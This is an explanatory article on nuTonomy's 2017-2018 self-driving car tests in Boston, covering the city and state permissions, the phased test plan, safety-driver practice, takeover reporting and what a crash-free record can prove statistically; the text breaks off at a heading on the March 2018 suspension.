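# Karl Iagnemma, nuTonomy and the 2017 Self-Driving Car Tests in Boston

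## nuTonomy and the legal permission to test in Boston

nuTonomy was a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that developed software for self-driving cars. In January 2017 it became the first company to test such a car on Boston's public streets. It did so under an agreement with the city and the state that gave it more freedom in steps, as it gained experience. Its chief executive was Karl Iagnemma, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it was to him that the Boston Transportation Department addressed its approvals.

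An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a car whose software steers, accelerates and brakes. Every AV in the Boston tests carried a safety driver, a trained employee at the wheel who watched the road and took control when needed. Engineers call that switch to manual driving a takeover. A second employee, the test engineer, sat in the front passenger seat, watched what the software detected and planned, and reported it to the safety driver. nuTonomy's eventual product was the robotaxi, an AV that passengers hail like a taxi.

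The engineering body SAE International sorts automation into levels, and the Massachusetts Autonomous Vehicles Working Group (2019), a state panel, reserved the word "autonomous" for levels 3 to 5. At level 3 the software does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over within seconds. At level 4 it needs no person as long as the car is driven only on set roads and in set weather conditions, and at level 5 it needs no person anywhere. A robotaxi without a driver would be at least level 4. The Boston permission never allowed one, because the state required a human in the car at all times.

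### Iagnemma and his company

Iagnemma studied at the University of Michigan and then at MIT, where he earned his doctorate and stayed on as a researcher. Nash (2016), in *Self-Driving Cars*, a podcast interview from July of that year, introduced him as a principal research scientist in mechanical engineering, director of MIT's Robotic Mobility Group and head of nuTonomy. He had founded the company with Emilio Frazzoli, also of MIT, and its software grew out of research in the laboratories they ran. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Self-Driving Cars Will Soon Hit the Streets of Boston*, dates the founding to 2013 and reports that the company had raised about $19.6 million by November 2016, part of it from an investment arm of Singapore's Economic Development Board.

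nuTonomy did not build cars. It fitted its software, sensors and computers to other makers' vehicles, and it was also writing the programs that a taxi fleet would need: hailing by smartphone, routing, and remote control by a human operator. For Boston it used a Renault Zoe, a small electric hatchback. Renault did not ordinarily sell the Zoe in the United States, so the car needed an exemption from the federal Environmental Protection Agency before it could run there at all.

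The company had already spent some months on public roads in Singapore, where it began a robotaxi trial in August 2016. Selected customers of Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing firm, could order one of its cars in and around the one-north business district, according to METRO Magazine. nuTonomy planned to launch a commercial service in Singapore in 2018. In *NuTonomy Hopes Seaport Tests of Self-Driving Cars Will Yield Safer Streets*, Wade (2016) quotes Iagnemma describing riders' reactions as "very positive". He said people got in hesitant or excited and soon accepted that the car drove much as anyone would, but he gave no figures and had a commercial interest in the service. nuTonomy (2017) told the City of Boston in a quarterly report that, before Singapore, it had tested on private tracks on three continents, starting in 2014. Boston was its first public-road test in an American city.

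Delphi, a car-parts maker that soon took the name Aptiv, bought nuTonomy in late 2017, before the first year of Boston tests was over. nuTonomy (2018) reported that it had "joined forces with Aptiv" that November. Iagnemma stayed, and was president of Aptiv Automated Mobility on Demand by July 2018, when *nuTonomy's on-road autonomous vehicle testing in Boston expands city-wide* (Stone, 2018) covered a later stage of the tests. The business later became a venture between Aptiv and the carmaker Hyundai, and has been called Motional since 2020. Iagnemma was still its contact with the state in April 2021, when the Massachusetts Department of Transportation (MassDOT, 2021) wrote to him at Motional to approve further testing.

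### Why the city wanted self-driving cars

Boston began considering self-driving cars through its long-term transportation plan, Go Boston 2030, for which officials had consulted thousands of residents. The plan's stated vision was zero deaths, injuries, disparities, emissions and stress. Self-driving cars seemed able to help with most of these.

The City of Boston (2016) put safety first when it announced the tests, citing a federal estimate that driver error is the critical reason for about 94% of crashes. It also tied the project to Vision Zero, its pledge to end fatal and serious crashes by 2030. The agreement it later offered to other companies went further and referred to eliminating more than 90% of crashes caused by human error. The federal estimate does not support that claim, because it covers only the mistakes of human drivers and not those that software would make in their place.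 In 2019 the state's working group was more careful, and was not certain that every such technology would help bring deaths to zero.

The city also hoped AVs would improve access for older people, people with impaired sight and neighborhoods without rapid transit, and reduce the number of cars on the road. But AVs would free no street space if every household owned one, so the mayor's policy named shared, electric fleets as Boston's preference.

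Modelling published after the street tests had begun gave the preference some support. Lang, Rüßmann and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group worked with the city, the World Economic Forum and the MIT Media Lab to simulate a day's traffic in 0.45 square kilometers of downtown Boston. In one scenario, people moved partly to private AVs and partly to shared ones, and the number of vehicles and the average travel time each fell by 11%. In the other, on-demand fleets of electric AVs replaced private cars altogether, and the number of vehicles fell by 28% and travel time by 30%. But the second scenario also cut public transit's share of trips from 56% to 34%, with autonomous shuttle buses taking up much of the difference, and the model left out walking and cycling. Boston's policy gave priority to transit, walking and cycling, so the simulation supports the city's plan less than it first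 appears to.

The City of Boston warns on its *Autonomous vehicles* page that the cars "could displace an important workforce and encourage both sprawl and congestion". Lang and colleagues explained that congestion might grow because cheap and easy rides would lead people to take trips they would not otherwise make, and empty cars might circle the block to avoid paying for parking. The city responded by starting tests early, while it still had a say in how companies used the technology. Gina Fiandaca, the city's transportation commissioner, also hoped to learn what the city itself would have to do, including with its signs and pavement markings, she told WBUR in *Boston Partners With Local Startup To Test Self-Driving Cars On City Roads*.

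### From the executive orders to the first drive

In 2016, Massachusetts law neither expressly allowed nor prohibited testing an AV with a backup driver on public roads, so a company could have argued that it did not need permission. Two executive orders, both signed on 20 October 2016, closed that gap without new legislation.

Governor Charlie Baker's Executive Order 572 set up the working group, made up of state transportation, public safety and economic development officials and members chosen by the legislature's leaders. It also required any company seeking permission to test to sign a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with MassDOT and with every municipality or state agency whose roads it meant to use, and then apply to MassDOT for approval. According to the governor's press release, which 周菊子 (2016) reprinted on the news blog Boston Orange, the application had to show that the vehicle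 had passed a state inspection, that it could run "without undue risk to public safety", and that a person would be inside whenever it moved.

Mayor Martin Walsh's order put Fiandaca in charge of the city's AV oversight and required her department to publish testing guidelines, with support from the Mayor's Office of New Urban Mechanics, the city's innovation team. According to the full text, in the City of Boston's *Autonomous Vehicles Boston Documents* (2022), the guidelines would at first limit the time, place and manner of testing, "but give greater latitude to partners as their performance justifies". Later steps were based on this principle. The order also required regular public reports and a serious commitment to people whose jobs might change.

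Iagnemma told Wade that city and state officials had approached nuTonomy and that the city chose the test site. This was the Raymond L. Flynn Marine Park, a 191-acre industrial area on the South Boston waterfront with stop signs, trucks, buses and cyclists but no traffic lights. The city and nuTonomy worked out the MOU and a test plan at the same time. The test plan had phases, each with its own limits, and measured early progress in autonomous miles, meaning miles driven with the software in control. Both documents date from 16 November 2016, and the city announced the partnership five days later.

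The state's working group dates the first memorandum to December instead. The city's announcement mentions only that nuTonomy had signed, so a late signature by another party might explain the difference, but Lang and colleagues say that all three parties signed in November.

Even with the MOU, nuTonomy needed MassDOT to approve its application before it could test on the road, which MassDOT did on 23 December. "We are ready to go," Iagnemma said in Government Technology's *Boston's First Self-Driving Car to Hit the Streets*, a reprinted Boston Herald story, adding that the company could have started at any time in the previous couple of weeks. By contrast, Uber refused that same month to get a permit for its self-driving cars in California, and ended up moving the tests to Arizona.

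The better-supported date for the first street test is 4 January 2017, though some accounts give 3 January. The earlier date comes from the plan, which the Herald reported in late December, for the car to go out the following Tuesday. The later date comes from people who were there. GBH (2017), a Boston public broadcaster, described the white Renault making laps of the Marine Park on Wednesday afternoon before a crowd of news photographers, and called it the car's "inaugural journey". Metro mentioned a rain delay, which would explain the difference.

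### What the memorandum required

The published text is the City of Boston's *Template MOU for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Boston* (2017), last updated on 20 January 2017, two months after nuTonomy's own agreement. It shows the terms for companies that came later. nuTonomy's terms were probably the same in outline, since WBUR's November 2016 account of its memorandum already included the state inspection and the person inside the car. They may have differed in details such as the exact sums and the rules for ending the agreement.

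Under the template a company applied to MassDOT with seven things:

1. its history with AVs, including testing off and on public roads and any crashes;
2. a safety assessment in line with federal guidance, or something similar;
3. a driving plan naming the roads and areas for the tests;
4. the year, make, model and identification number of each vehicle;
5. information about the drivers;
6. a summary of the drivers' training;
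7. proof of insurance, or a surety bond, for at least $5 million.

MassDOT's approval applied to a particular vehicle, and the company had to carry the approval in that vehicle. The car also needed a current inspection sticker, a "Test" registration plate and a sign showing other road users what kind of vehicle it was. Other clauses set the drivers' qualifications and the procedure after a crash.

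The insurance covered judgments for death, injury or property damage. The company also agreed to defend the city, the state, MassDOT, the Registry of Motor Vehicles and their employees against any third party's claim arising from the tests, and to bear the cost. This indemnity has no upper limit, makes no exception for a public body's own mistakes, and remains in force after the agreement ends. If a court had awarded more than the policy covered, the company would have had to pay the rest. If nuTonomy's terms were similar, it would have faced that risk having raised less than $20 million in total.

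The rules for ending the agreement are looser. The template sets a goal of at least 1,000 miles of travel, or 100 hours of operation, or both, as a "full and fair test", and the agreement ends when the company reaches it. The agreement can also end if two of the three parties agree to stop and a date is then set, or "for good cause", which the template does not define. The city and state together could therefore end the testing against the company's wishes. Whether either could do so alone would have depended on what counted as good cause. In practice, the goal did not end the program, because new approvals extended it for years. The approval that MassDOT sent to Iagnemma in 2021 ran to January 2022.

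### Who could refuse what

MassDOT had the first veto over AV testing. It stated in a 2019 guide for applicants that only its approval authorizes testing on public ways, and that it may approve or deny any application.

The city had two powers over the tests. It could decline to sign the MOU, without which the state's process could not go ahead on Boston's streets, and it could keep a company in its current phase. The second power mattered more from week to week, since nuTonomy needed the city's written permission to move to harder streets. That power rested largely on the agreement. State law lets municipalities regulate some kinds of vehicle on local roads, but as the working group noted, they cannot bar commercially registered passenger cars from streets that are open to private ones. Boston might have struggled to keep a Renault Zoe off its streets by ordinance, but it did not need one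 because the governor's order required the city's signature.

Neither approval covered every street in the city. The Massachusetts Port Authority (Massport) sets the rules for the roads it owns, some of which are in the Seaport, the busier waterfront district around the Marine Park. The state's Department of Conservation and Recreation does the same for its parkways, and the template required written consent from the owner of any private way. When the City of Boston (2017) let nuTonomy into the Seaport that April, its letter to Iagnemma covered only city-managed roads, and he needed a separate agreement with Massport for the rest.

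## How the city widened the test area step by step

Once the cars were on the road, the test plan governed where they could go next. In *The Purpose of Boston's Autonomous Vehicle Testing Program*, the City of Boston told companies, "As you gain experience on our streets, you gain flexibility". The text is written for any company that wants to test, but its terms for the Seaport match those the city later quoted to nuTonomy from the November 2016 plan.

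| Phase | Place | Time and weather | Needed before applying for the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off city streets | No limits | Proof of basic skills |
| B1 | Marine Park | Daylight, no precipitation | 100 miles |
| B2 | Marine Park | Day and night, some precipitation | 100 miles |
| C1 | South Boston waterfront | Daylight, no precipitation | 200 miles |
| C2 | South Boston waterfront | Day and night, some precipitation | 200 miles |
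| D1 | Citywide, on roads with limits up to 30 mph | Daylight, no precipitation | 400 miles |
| D2 | Citywide, on roads with limits up to 30 mph | Day and night, some precipitation | Last phase |

In Phase A, a company had to show that a driver could easily take over manually, that the emergency brake and emergency stop worked, and that the car could alert the driver to take control. The car also had to brake by itself for obstacles and handle basic driving, such as staying in its lane.

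Testing in each new area began in daylight and dry weather. In the second stage, the city required companies to drive at night and in precipitation. It set no minimum share of miles for either, so a company could have met the requirement with very few wet miles.

After completing the miles required in one phase, a company could apply to enter the next by submitting documents confirming the "safe, successful completion" of its current phase. The city reviewed the documents and answered in writing. It set itself no deadline and did not further define "safe" or "successful".

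The milestones add up to 1,000 miles, the distance the city treats as a full and fair test in its template memorandum. A company that drove only the minimum in each phase would have reached 1,000 miles just as it qualified for the last phase.

### From the Marine Park to the Seaport

nuTonomy finished its first 100 miles within about six weeks of the January start. Some of the early lessons were very local. A single seagull on the road is small enough for the software to ignore, but a dozen standing together looked to it like one large, unknown object, according to The Drive's *NuTonomy’s Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks*. At that point the company was waiting for the city's permission to drive at night and in bad weather.

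The city approved Phase B2 on 14 February 2017. By 2 March nuTonomy had driven the required 100 miles, about 70 of them in the evening. On 27 March Iagnemma wrote to ask for Phase C. He cited more than 230 autonomous miles in Boston; B1 and B2 together required 200. Commissioner Fiandaca approved C1 on 24 April.

The second approval came 69 days after the first. nuTonomy finished the required driving in 16 days and applied 25 days later, and the city approved the application 28 days after that. The mileage requirement therefore did little to slow the company down at this stage.

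Fiandaca's letter for the City of Boston (2017) opened the Seaport and the neighboring Fort Point district to testing. The test area ran from Seaport Boulevard and Northern Avenue in the north to West First and West Second Streets in the south, and from Dorchester Avenue in the west to Pappas Way in the east. For the first 200 miles, nuTonomy was again limited to driving by day and in fair weather.

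The Seaport had traffic lights, bridges, multi-lane roads, left turns and many more pedestrians and cyclists than the Marine Park, and Fiandaca wrote that the city was very interested in how the cars would handle them. She also noted that safety drivers had been taking over from the software around emergency vehicles and in construction zones. She asked for "continued attention to these situations" because there was construction throughout the Seaport, but she did not set a target for reducing the takeovers or make the approval depend on one.

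She also asked nuTonomy to appear as a featured partner in two public events later that year. She phrased this as a favor, but the published plan already required every company to take part in at least two community events or collaborative activities, where it would demonstrate its technology and answer questions.

The software had to handle more on the new streets. nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report Second Quarter 2017* (2017) describes how the company adapted its traffic-light detection from Singapore's signals to Boston's and drove on roads with two or three lanes in each direction. Its cars also crossed the Summer Street and Congress Street bridges, changed lanes around double-parked delivery trucks, and met jaywalkers in the western half of the Seaport.

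Massport owned one section of Congress Street, and nuTonomy reported that it did not let the software drive there until Massport agreed. Almost a year after the Seaport approval, people were still driving the cars manually on some Massport streets, according to nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report 1st Quarter 2018* (2018).

By the time of its second-quarter report, nuTonomy had asked the city for approval for Phase C2, which would allow it to test in the Seaport in bad weather. In the report, the company says it has exceeded the 400 autonomous miles required for "Phases B1, B2, and C2". "C2" is evidently a slip for C1, because the requirements for B1, B2 and C1 add up to 400 miles and nuTonomy was still waiting for an answer on C2.

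The answer most likely came during the third quarter of 2017. According to nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report 4th Quarter 2017* (2018), the company stated in its third-quarter report that it had passed the 600 miles required for all four phases from B1 to C2. That autumn it carried passengers in two further phases, C3 and C4, which were not in the original sequence and had no mileage requirement.

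### The citywide approval of June 2018

In June 2018 the city gave nuTonomy permission to test across Boston. The company's general counsel, Matt Wansley, said the test area would grow from 0.9 square miles to 49, according to Transport Topics' *Boston OKs Citywide Tests of nuTonomy Self-Driving Cars*. The larger figure is about the area of the whole city, and it overstates what nuTonomy gained, because the permission covered only roads that the city or MassDOT owned or managed and that had speed limits of 35 mph or less. It excluded Massport's streets and the state's parkways.

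The approval came three months after an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Her death had also led to a suspension of the Boston tests. Fiandaca defended the decision in the City of Boston announcement, saying the city had monitored nuTonomy for two years and was confident in its commitment to safety.

The City of Boston's *Amendment to nuTonomy's Testing Plan* replaced D1 and D2 of the original plan with a single Phase D. nuTonomy could drive by day or night from the start, and in light precipitation, fog and cold. The city raised the speed limit for eligible roads from 30 to 35 mph and dropped the 400-mile milestone. Night and wet-weather driving, which the old D2 would have required, became optional.

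The old plan was based on the idea that cars should first drive unfamiliar streets in easy conditions. The city dropped that precaution just as the number of unfamiliar streets grew most. It had some reason to do so, since nuTonomy had already driven at night and in the rain in the Seaport. But driving in the rain on Summer Street only partly prepares a car for rain in a neighborhood where the junctions and people's habits are different. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Transport Topics that the cars would encounter things "they've never seen before", but he also thought that driving there was the only way to make progress.

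nuTonomy no longer had to wait for a letter of approval for each new area. An AV company usually begins by having people drive its cars around a district to record data for a detailed map. nuTonomy now had to tell the city and MassDOT before it switched from mapping to autonomous driving, and update them at least once a month on where it was doing either. The city could still intervene because it had reserved the right to change the program's requirements "in its sole discretion". But it would have had to act to stop an expansion, whereas under the old plan it could have done so by not replying.

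This left the pace largely to nuTonomy. Wansley said the company would "move out incrementally", starting with South Boston, and had already identified some difficult places, including Broadway, where local drivers treat one lane as two. nuTonomy planned to add cars over the summer, but it had five at the time, too few to cover 49 square miles quickly.

### Iagnemma's account of working with officials

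Iagnemma's public remarks about the officials were short and polite. When the city announced the tests in November 2016, he described Boston and Massachusetts as leaders in rethinking transportation and said "we are grateful for their partnership", according to The Drum's *Self-driving car to test its skills in Boston*. A month later, he may have been a little impatient when he told the Boston Herald that the company was "just waiting for this final approval", as quoted in The Verge Today's *Boston’s first self-driving car tests will start next week* (2016).

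In a private letter to Fiandaca at the end of the first passenger pilot, Iagnemma (2017) went through the measurements the city had asked for, including the passengers' home zip codes, and thanked her for her "continued support of our testing efforts". In the June 2018 announcement, he called the city's recognition of the company's "exceptional safety record" an important milestone.

Iagnemma was thanking people whose next approval he needed, so these remarks are not strong evidence of what he thought of the process. His comments to interviewers about the engineering are more useful. In Flyover Labs' *Karl Iagnemma, CEO and Co-Founder of nuTonomy* (2017), an interview published on the day the city approved B2, he said the company did most of its testing in good weather to solve the "easy case" first. He expected the first robotaxis to run in closed or bounded areas, because a boundary makes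 the technical problem easier and lowers the risk of liability. He thought no developer was yet ready to take the driver out of a car on dense city streets.

In its plan, the city asked for much the same things: a small test area, good weather first and a driver at the wheel. Iagnemma would probably have tested in a similar order without the plan, which may be why he had few objections to it.

He said in CBS News' *Cambridge-Based Company To Start Testing Self-Driving Cars On Boston Streets* that a service in Boston would have to wait "a little bit longer" than one in Singapore because of Boston's weather and complex traffic, and that the first step there was to collect data and build maps. He told The Drum that the software had to be adjusted for each city and its laws. It might, for example, accelerate more slowly in one place or pause for less time at stop signs. The company had plenty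 of practice driving in rain in Singapore, including monsoon downpours, but by February 2017 it had driven only a little in snow.

He made a bolder claim in Fox Business' *Self-Driving Car Startup Bringing its Fleet to Boston*, saying that a car able to drive well in Boston could "drive well anywhere". This is hard to reconcile with what he said about adapting the software to each city. In all these interviews he compared roads, drivers and weather, but did not say whether Singapore's officials were easier or harder to work with than Boston's.

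nuTonomy's unsigned reports to the city go into more detail on the local differences, and they do not support the bolder claim either. By early 2018 the company could compare Boston and Singapore with Las Vegas and Pittsburgh, where Aptiv was testing. It found that traffic-light patterns and the number of cyclists varied, that Las Vegas did not let cars stop in the roadway to pick up passengers, and that drivers in different cities even had their own ways of double parking. The reports regularly thank the governor and the mayor, and some of them thank Fiandaca, but those are the company's courtesies and cannot be read as Iagnemma's own words.

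### What the city demanded and what it left to the company

The documents support Iagnemma's description of a cooperative relationship and show how much the city relied on nuTonomy's own evidence. The city decided when the company could enter the Seaport, and it required immediate notice of any crash, a crash report within 24 hours and a usage report every quarter. Within an approved area, nuTonomy chose its own routes. It also had a say in choosing the area, since the plan described the second test district as "mutually-agreed upon".

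nuTonomy also counted its own miles and judged its own progress. The plan set no limit on how often a safety driver might take over, and after Phase A it provided for no driving test in front of a city examiner. Distance is a poor measure of skill, since 100 quiet miles and 100 difficult ones count the same. Fiandaca's comments on construction zones show that her department was reading about more than the mileage, but how well the cars had to perform was left to its judgment.

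The city was also lenient about reporting. Under the plan, each quarterly report was supposed to give the miles driven by each vehicle. nuTonomy named the streets it used, but it gave its mileage only as more than 400 and later more than 600, and it was still repeating the second figure at the end of 2018. It added that Boston accounted for a small fraction of its driving worldwide. Fiandaca called the company "very transparent" in June 2018, but residents could not work out from the published reports how far its cars had driven in Boston. The city may have received fuller numbers privately.

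Iagnemma returned to the subject in February 2026, when he no longer ran a self-driving car company and was chief executive of the warehouse-robot maker Vecna Robotics. "There has to be clarity and even if it is somewhat burdensome," he said, people would still invest in Massachusetts (State House News Service, *Industry Seeks Massachusetts Foothold for Driverless Cars*, 2026). This fits his behavior in 2017. In 2026 he had less to gain from flattering the city, although he was speaking on a panel about attracting self-driving car companies to the state.

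### The permission since 2018

nuTonomy used little of its citywide permission. It named 24 streets for autonomous driving in nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report 3rd Quarter 2018* (2018), up from seven at the start of the year, but all of them were in the Seaport or on the edge of South Boston. The list was the same in nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report 4th Quarter 2018* (2019). In the fall of 2021 its successor, Motional, took cars to a dozen neighborhoods to test how passengers used the service, with people driving throughout. The City of Boston reported no autonomous testing in the areas beyond the waterfront.

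The permission later became narrower. MassDOT (2024) approved two Motional cars and two named drivers for Boston until 31 January 2026, at no more than 25 mph and in weather no worse than light rain or fog. In October 2025 Motional was still the only company with permission to test in Massachusetts, but it had not driven on the state's roads that year, according to the City of Somerville's *AV update* (2025). In March 2026 the 2024 approval letter was still the last one listed in MassDOT's *Automated Driving Systems in Massachusetts*, so it is unclear whether Motional's permission has lapsed.

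Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, announced plans in February 2026 to come to Boston, with people driving its cars until the state legalizes driverless ones. City councilors had already proposed an ordinance that would ban self-driving cars until the city had studied their effect on ride-share drivers' jobs and set permit rules, and would then require a human operator, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). The chair of the council committee said the ordinance needed more work before a vote, Claims Journal (2025) reported.

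State legislators had competing bills before them. According to BillTrack50, one bill, which had industry support, would have allowed driverless fleets and barred cities from adding their own rules or fees. That would have ended the kind of control Boston had over nuTonomy. The other bill, which unions supported, would have required a human operator. Between April and July 2026, the legislature's transportation committee sent the House and Senate versions of both bills to further study, which usually ends a bill's chances for the session. The last was sent to study in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3245* (2026). A company that wants to test in Boston therefore still needs the same kinds of permission that nuTonomy needed in 2016.

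## What the safety drivers did and what the safety record shows

A driver cannot watch the street and a computer screen at the same time, so nuTonomy had the test engineer watch the screen. It showed the objects the software had detected on and near the road and the car's planned path. The engineer talked continuously with the safety driver, who therefore knew what the car was about to do. If the software had not detected a cyclist, for example, the engineer could tell the driver, who could get ready to brake.

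This is nuTonomy's own account, which the City of Boston (2018) published in a safety document that March. A reporter who rode in one of the company's cars in Singapore saw a similar routine, in which the safety driver got an okay from the engineer before pressing the button for autonomous driving (IEEE Spectrum, *After Mastering Singapore’s Streets*).

The second person was probably nuTonomy's own precaution, at least at first. The requirements in the city's document mention only a safety driver, but three months later Boston magazine's *Boston Just Gave the OK to Citywide Tests of Self-Driving Cars* reported that each car had to carry two people. Optimus Ride, another company testing in Boston, also used two-person crews.

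### Who could be a safety driver

Legally, a safety driver only had to be at least 21, hold a valid license, and have no conviction or pending case for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. The published rules required no driving test and set no minimum hours of training.

nuTonomy went well beyond this. It screened its drivers, taught them in a classroom and had them practice on a closed course, and it hired outside firms to teach defensive driving. Trainers and engineers signed off each module. The whole process took several months, and training continued as the software changed. Optimus Ride trained its crews for two weeks. The city accepted both programs, so the quality of the person at the wheel depended mostly on the company.

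### From simulation to the street

nuTonomy tested new versions of its software in two stages before crews took them onto public streets. It first ran each version in computer simulations, which recreated difficult situations its cars had encountered on the road and standard ones used across the industry. If the software did well, the company put it through a set of maneuvers on a private track.

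nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report Q1 2018* (2018) describes a new track at Devens, Massachusetts, with a former airfield and the unused roads of an old military housing area. A year later, the company had a long-term agreement for exclusive use of its closed course, where it planned to build something closer to a city street.

The sequence let nuTonomy practice a dangerous situation many times without exposing anyone to it. But the company did not publish the scores a new version needed to move from one stage to the next, so it is hard to say how strict the process was.

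### What nuTonomy had to report

Under the City of Boston's template memorandum, a company had to contact the city and MassDOT within 24 hours of a crash and send a report on the details and possible causes within five days. It then had to suspend testing until the initial cause was known and the company had made any necessary corrections. This applied regardless of fault.

Testing could restart fairly quickly if the crash was minor, damaged only property and did not result from a technical failure. After a death, an injury, major damage or a possible technical failure, the city and state could keep the cars off the road for a fuller investigation. The test plan was stricter about time and called for a first written report within 24 hours, with a more detailed analysis to follow.

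The quarterly reports were supposed to cover ordinary driving. The City of Boston asked nuTonomy to report failures and disruptions in autonomous mode, and to describe any "unintended transitions" from the software to the safety driver. nuTonomy's standard answer was that it had experienced no "unanticipated" failures or disruptions, and that its drivers took over in certain situations because of known limitations of the software. The word "unanticipated" excluded cases such as a car being unable to get past a construction site, if nuTonomy already knew that this might happen.

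### When the drivers took over

nuTonomy told its safety drivers to take control whenever they felt uncomfortable or unsafe. Its report for the second quarter of 2017 lists five situations in which they did so:

1. emergency vehicles were using their lights and sirens;
2. police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection;
3. construction vehicles were blocking the lane;
4. oncoming vehicles were crossing the lane line;
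5. other vehicles near the car were behaving erratically.

All five were still on the list in early 2019, with bicycles added to the fourth. Other situations came and went.

| Quarter | Takeover situations besides the usual five |
|---|---|
| Q2 2017 | None |
| Q4 2017 | Pulling over to the curb for passengers |
| Q1 2018 | Pulling over to the curb for real or simulated passengers; flooded roads; large snowbanks in the lane |
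| Q3 2018 | None |
| Q4 2018 | None |
| Q1 2019 | Rapidly worsening weather |

Most of the changes match what the cars were doing at the time. The curb is first mentioned in nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report Q4 2017* (2018), which covers the months when the company first carried passengers in Boston. Mentions of floods and snowbanks appear after its first winter in the wider Seaport. Mentions of the curb stop later in 2018, perhaps because the software had improved, or just because the cars were making fewer passenger stops.

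The lists can also leave out progress. The entry for construction vehicles is worded the same as it was in 2017, even though by the fall of 2018 the cars could recognize traffic cones and concrete barriers, steer around them and follow shifted lanes, according to nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report Q3 2018* (2018). The drivers still took over when an officer was directing traffic, when work on both sides left only a narrow, improvised route, or when the layout changed so often that nuTonomy had not yet checked whether the car could manage it.

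nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report Q4 2018* (2019) says that glare from low evening sun also sometimes kept the software from reading traffic lights. The software treated a light as red until it could confirm a green. Stopping at a green light is safer than running a red one, but it can surprise the driver behind. nuTonomy adjusted its cameras, tried glare shields and trained the software on more low-light images. In the meantime, it taught its safety drivers to take over early. Glare is missing from that quarter's list of takeovers, so either no driver had to take over because of it or the list was incomplete.

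nuTonomy argued that a takeover does not show that the software would have failed. It wanted its drivers to be cautious, and expected many takeovers in situations that the car would have handled safely. This is a reasonable argument. If the city had treated every takeover as a failure, it would have given drivers a reason to wait too long.

But the argument would be easier to assess with numbers. Developers can estimate afterwards what a car would have done without a takeover, and nuTonomy was already recreating situations from the road in its simulations. It could have told the city how many takeovers there had been and in how many of them the simulated car crashed, but the reports give neither figure. They describe the kinds of takeover without a count or exact mileage, so nobody outside the company could work out the takeover rate or tell whether it was falling.

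Companies testing in California did publish such numbers. The Drive's *Report From Startup Drive.ai Shows Autonomous Cars Aren’t Perfect* gives figures for two of them in 2016. Drivers for Cruise, a General Motors company, took over 181 times in 9,776 miles, or about once every 54 miles. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 124 times in 635,000 miles, or about once every 5,100. These rates are a poor way to compare companies, since one may drive on much harder streets than another. Such rates would have been more useful in Boston, where nuTonomy drove the same few streets for two years.

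### What a record without crashes can prove

nuTonomy reported no collisions in Boston in the second quarter of 2017, and it was still reporting none in nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report Q1 2019* (2019), after more than two years on the streets. That is a good record as far as it goes.

On 18 October 2016, about a month before the Boston agreement, a nuTonomy car in Singapore hit a truck at low speed while changing lanes with two engineers on board (Liang, 2016, *Self-driving car hits truck in Singapore; no injuries*). According to the motoring magazine Torque, nuTonomy later blamed an "extremely rare combination of software anomalies" that affected how the car detected and responded to other vehicles. The company said it had fixed the problem. The crash shows that having a second person in the car does not always prevent a collision.

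How much the Boston record proves depends on how far the cars drove. Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of crashing in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest crash rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The answer is very close to 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might think it never happens.

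The only Boston distance that nuTonomy confirmed after 2017 was "more than 600" autonomous miles. For 600 miles, the rule of three gives 3/600, or one crash every 200 miles. A car that crashed that often would still have about a 5% chance of completing 600 miles without a crash. The confirmed miles therefore rule out only crash rates above one every 200 miles, which is already far worse than a typical human driver's rate.

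Human drivers do far better. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, gives a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the United States. Many small crashes go unreported, and allowing for them raises the rate to about 382, or one crash every 262,000 miles. The second figure is the fairer comparison because nuTonomy had to report every crash, however slight. At that rate, an average human driver would have about a 99.8% chance of driving 600 miles without a crash.

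nuTonomy's 600 miles without a crash are too few to show that its cars crashed as rarely as human drivers do. The national average crash rate includes highway driving, and crashes are probably more frequent per mile on busy city streets. But even if the human crash rate in the Seaport were ten times the national average, it would be only about one crash every 26,000 miles.

Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to work out how far self-driving cars would have to go to prove themselves. Their formula for the number of miles without a failure is

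*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

where *C* is the level of confidence and *R* is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure. At 95% confidence, a company would need about 785,000 miles without a crash to show that its cars crash no more often than people do, counting unreported crashes. Deaths are much rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the same test for deaths takes 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

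These are minimums, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, and that developers also need other methods. People were therefore wrong to cite nuTonomy's clean record on a few Boston streets as proof that its cars were safe, though it would be unfair to blame the company for failing to prove this.

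nuTonomy certainly drove more than 600 miles, since it went on testing after it had passed that figure. But the extra distance would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. If the true figure was 10,000 miles, the record would rule out rates above one crash every 3,300 miles or so. With 100,000 miles it would be one every 33,000, which is still about eight times the national human rate.

Optimus Ride disclosed more about its mileage than nuTonomy did. Optimus Ride's *Progress Report* (2017) lists over 340 autonomous miles, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Progress Report* (2018) lists more than 2,400, nearly half on city streets. nuTonomy could presumably have made its mileage public too, although the template memorandum also let officials ask for mileage in confidence.

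All these calculations apply to the car and its crew together, so a mile in which a safety driver prevented a crash counts as crash-free. The record is therefore some evidence of how safe the tests were for people in the Seaport, which was the city's immediate concern. It is much weaker evidence of how safe a robotaxi would be with nobody at the wheel, because the software might have crashed in some of the situations where the drivers took over.

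### The suspension of March 2018

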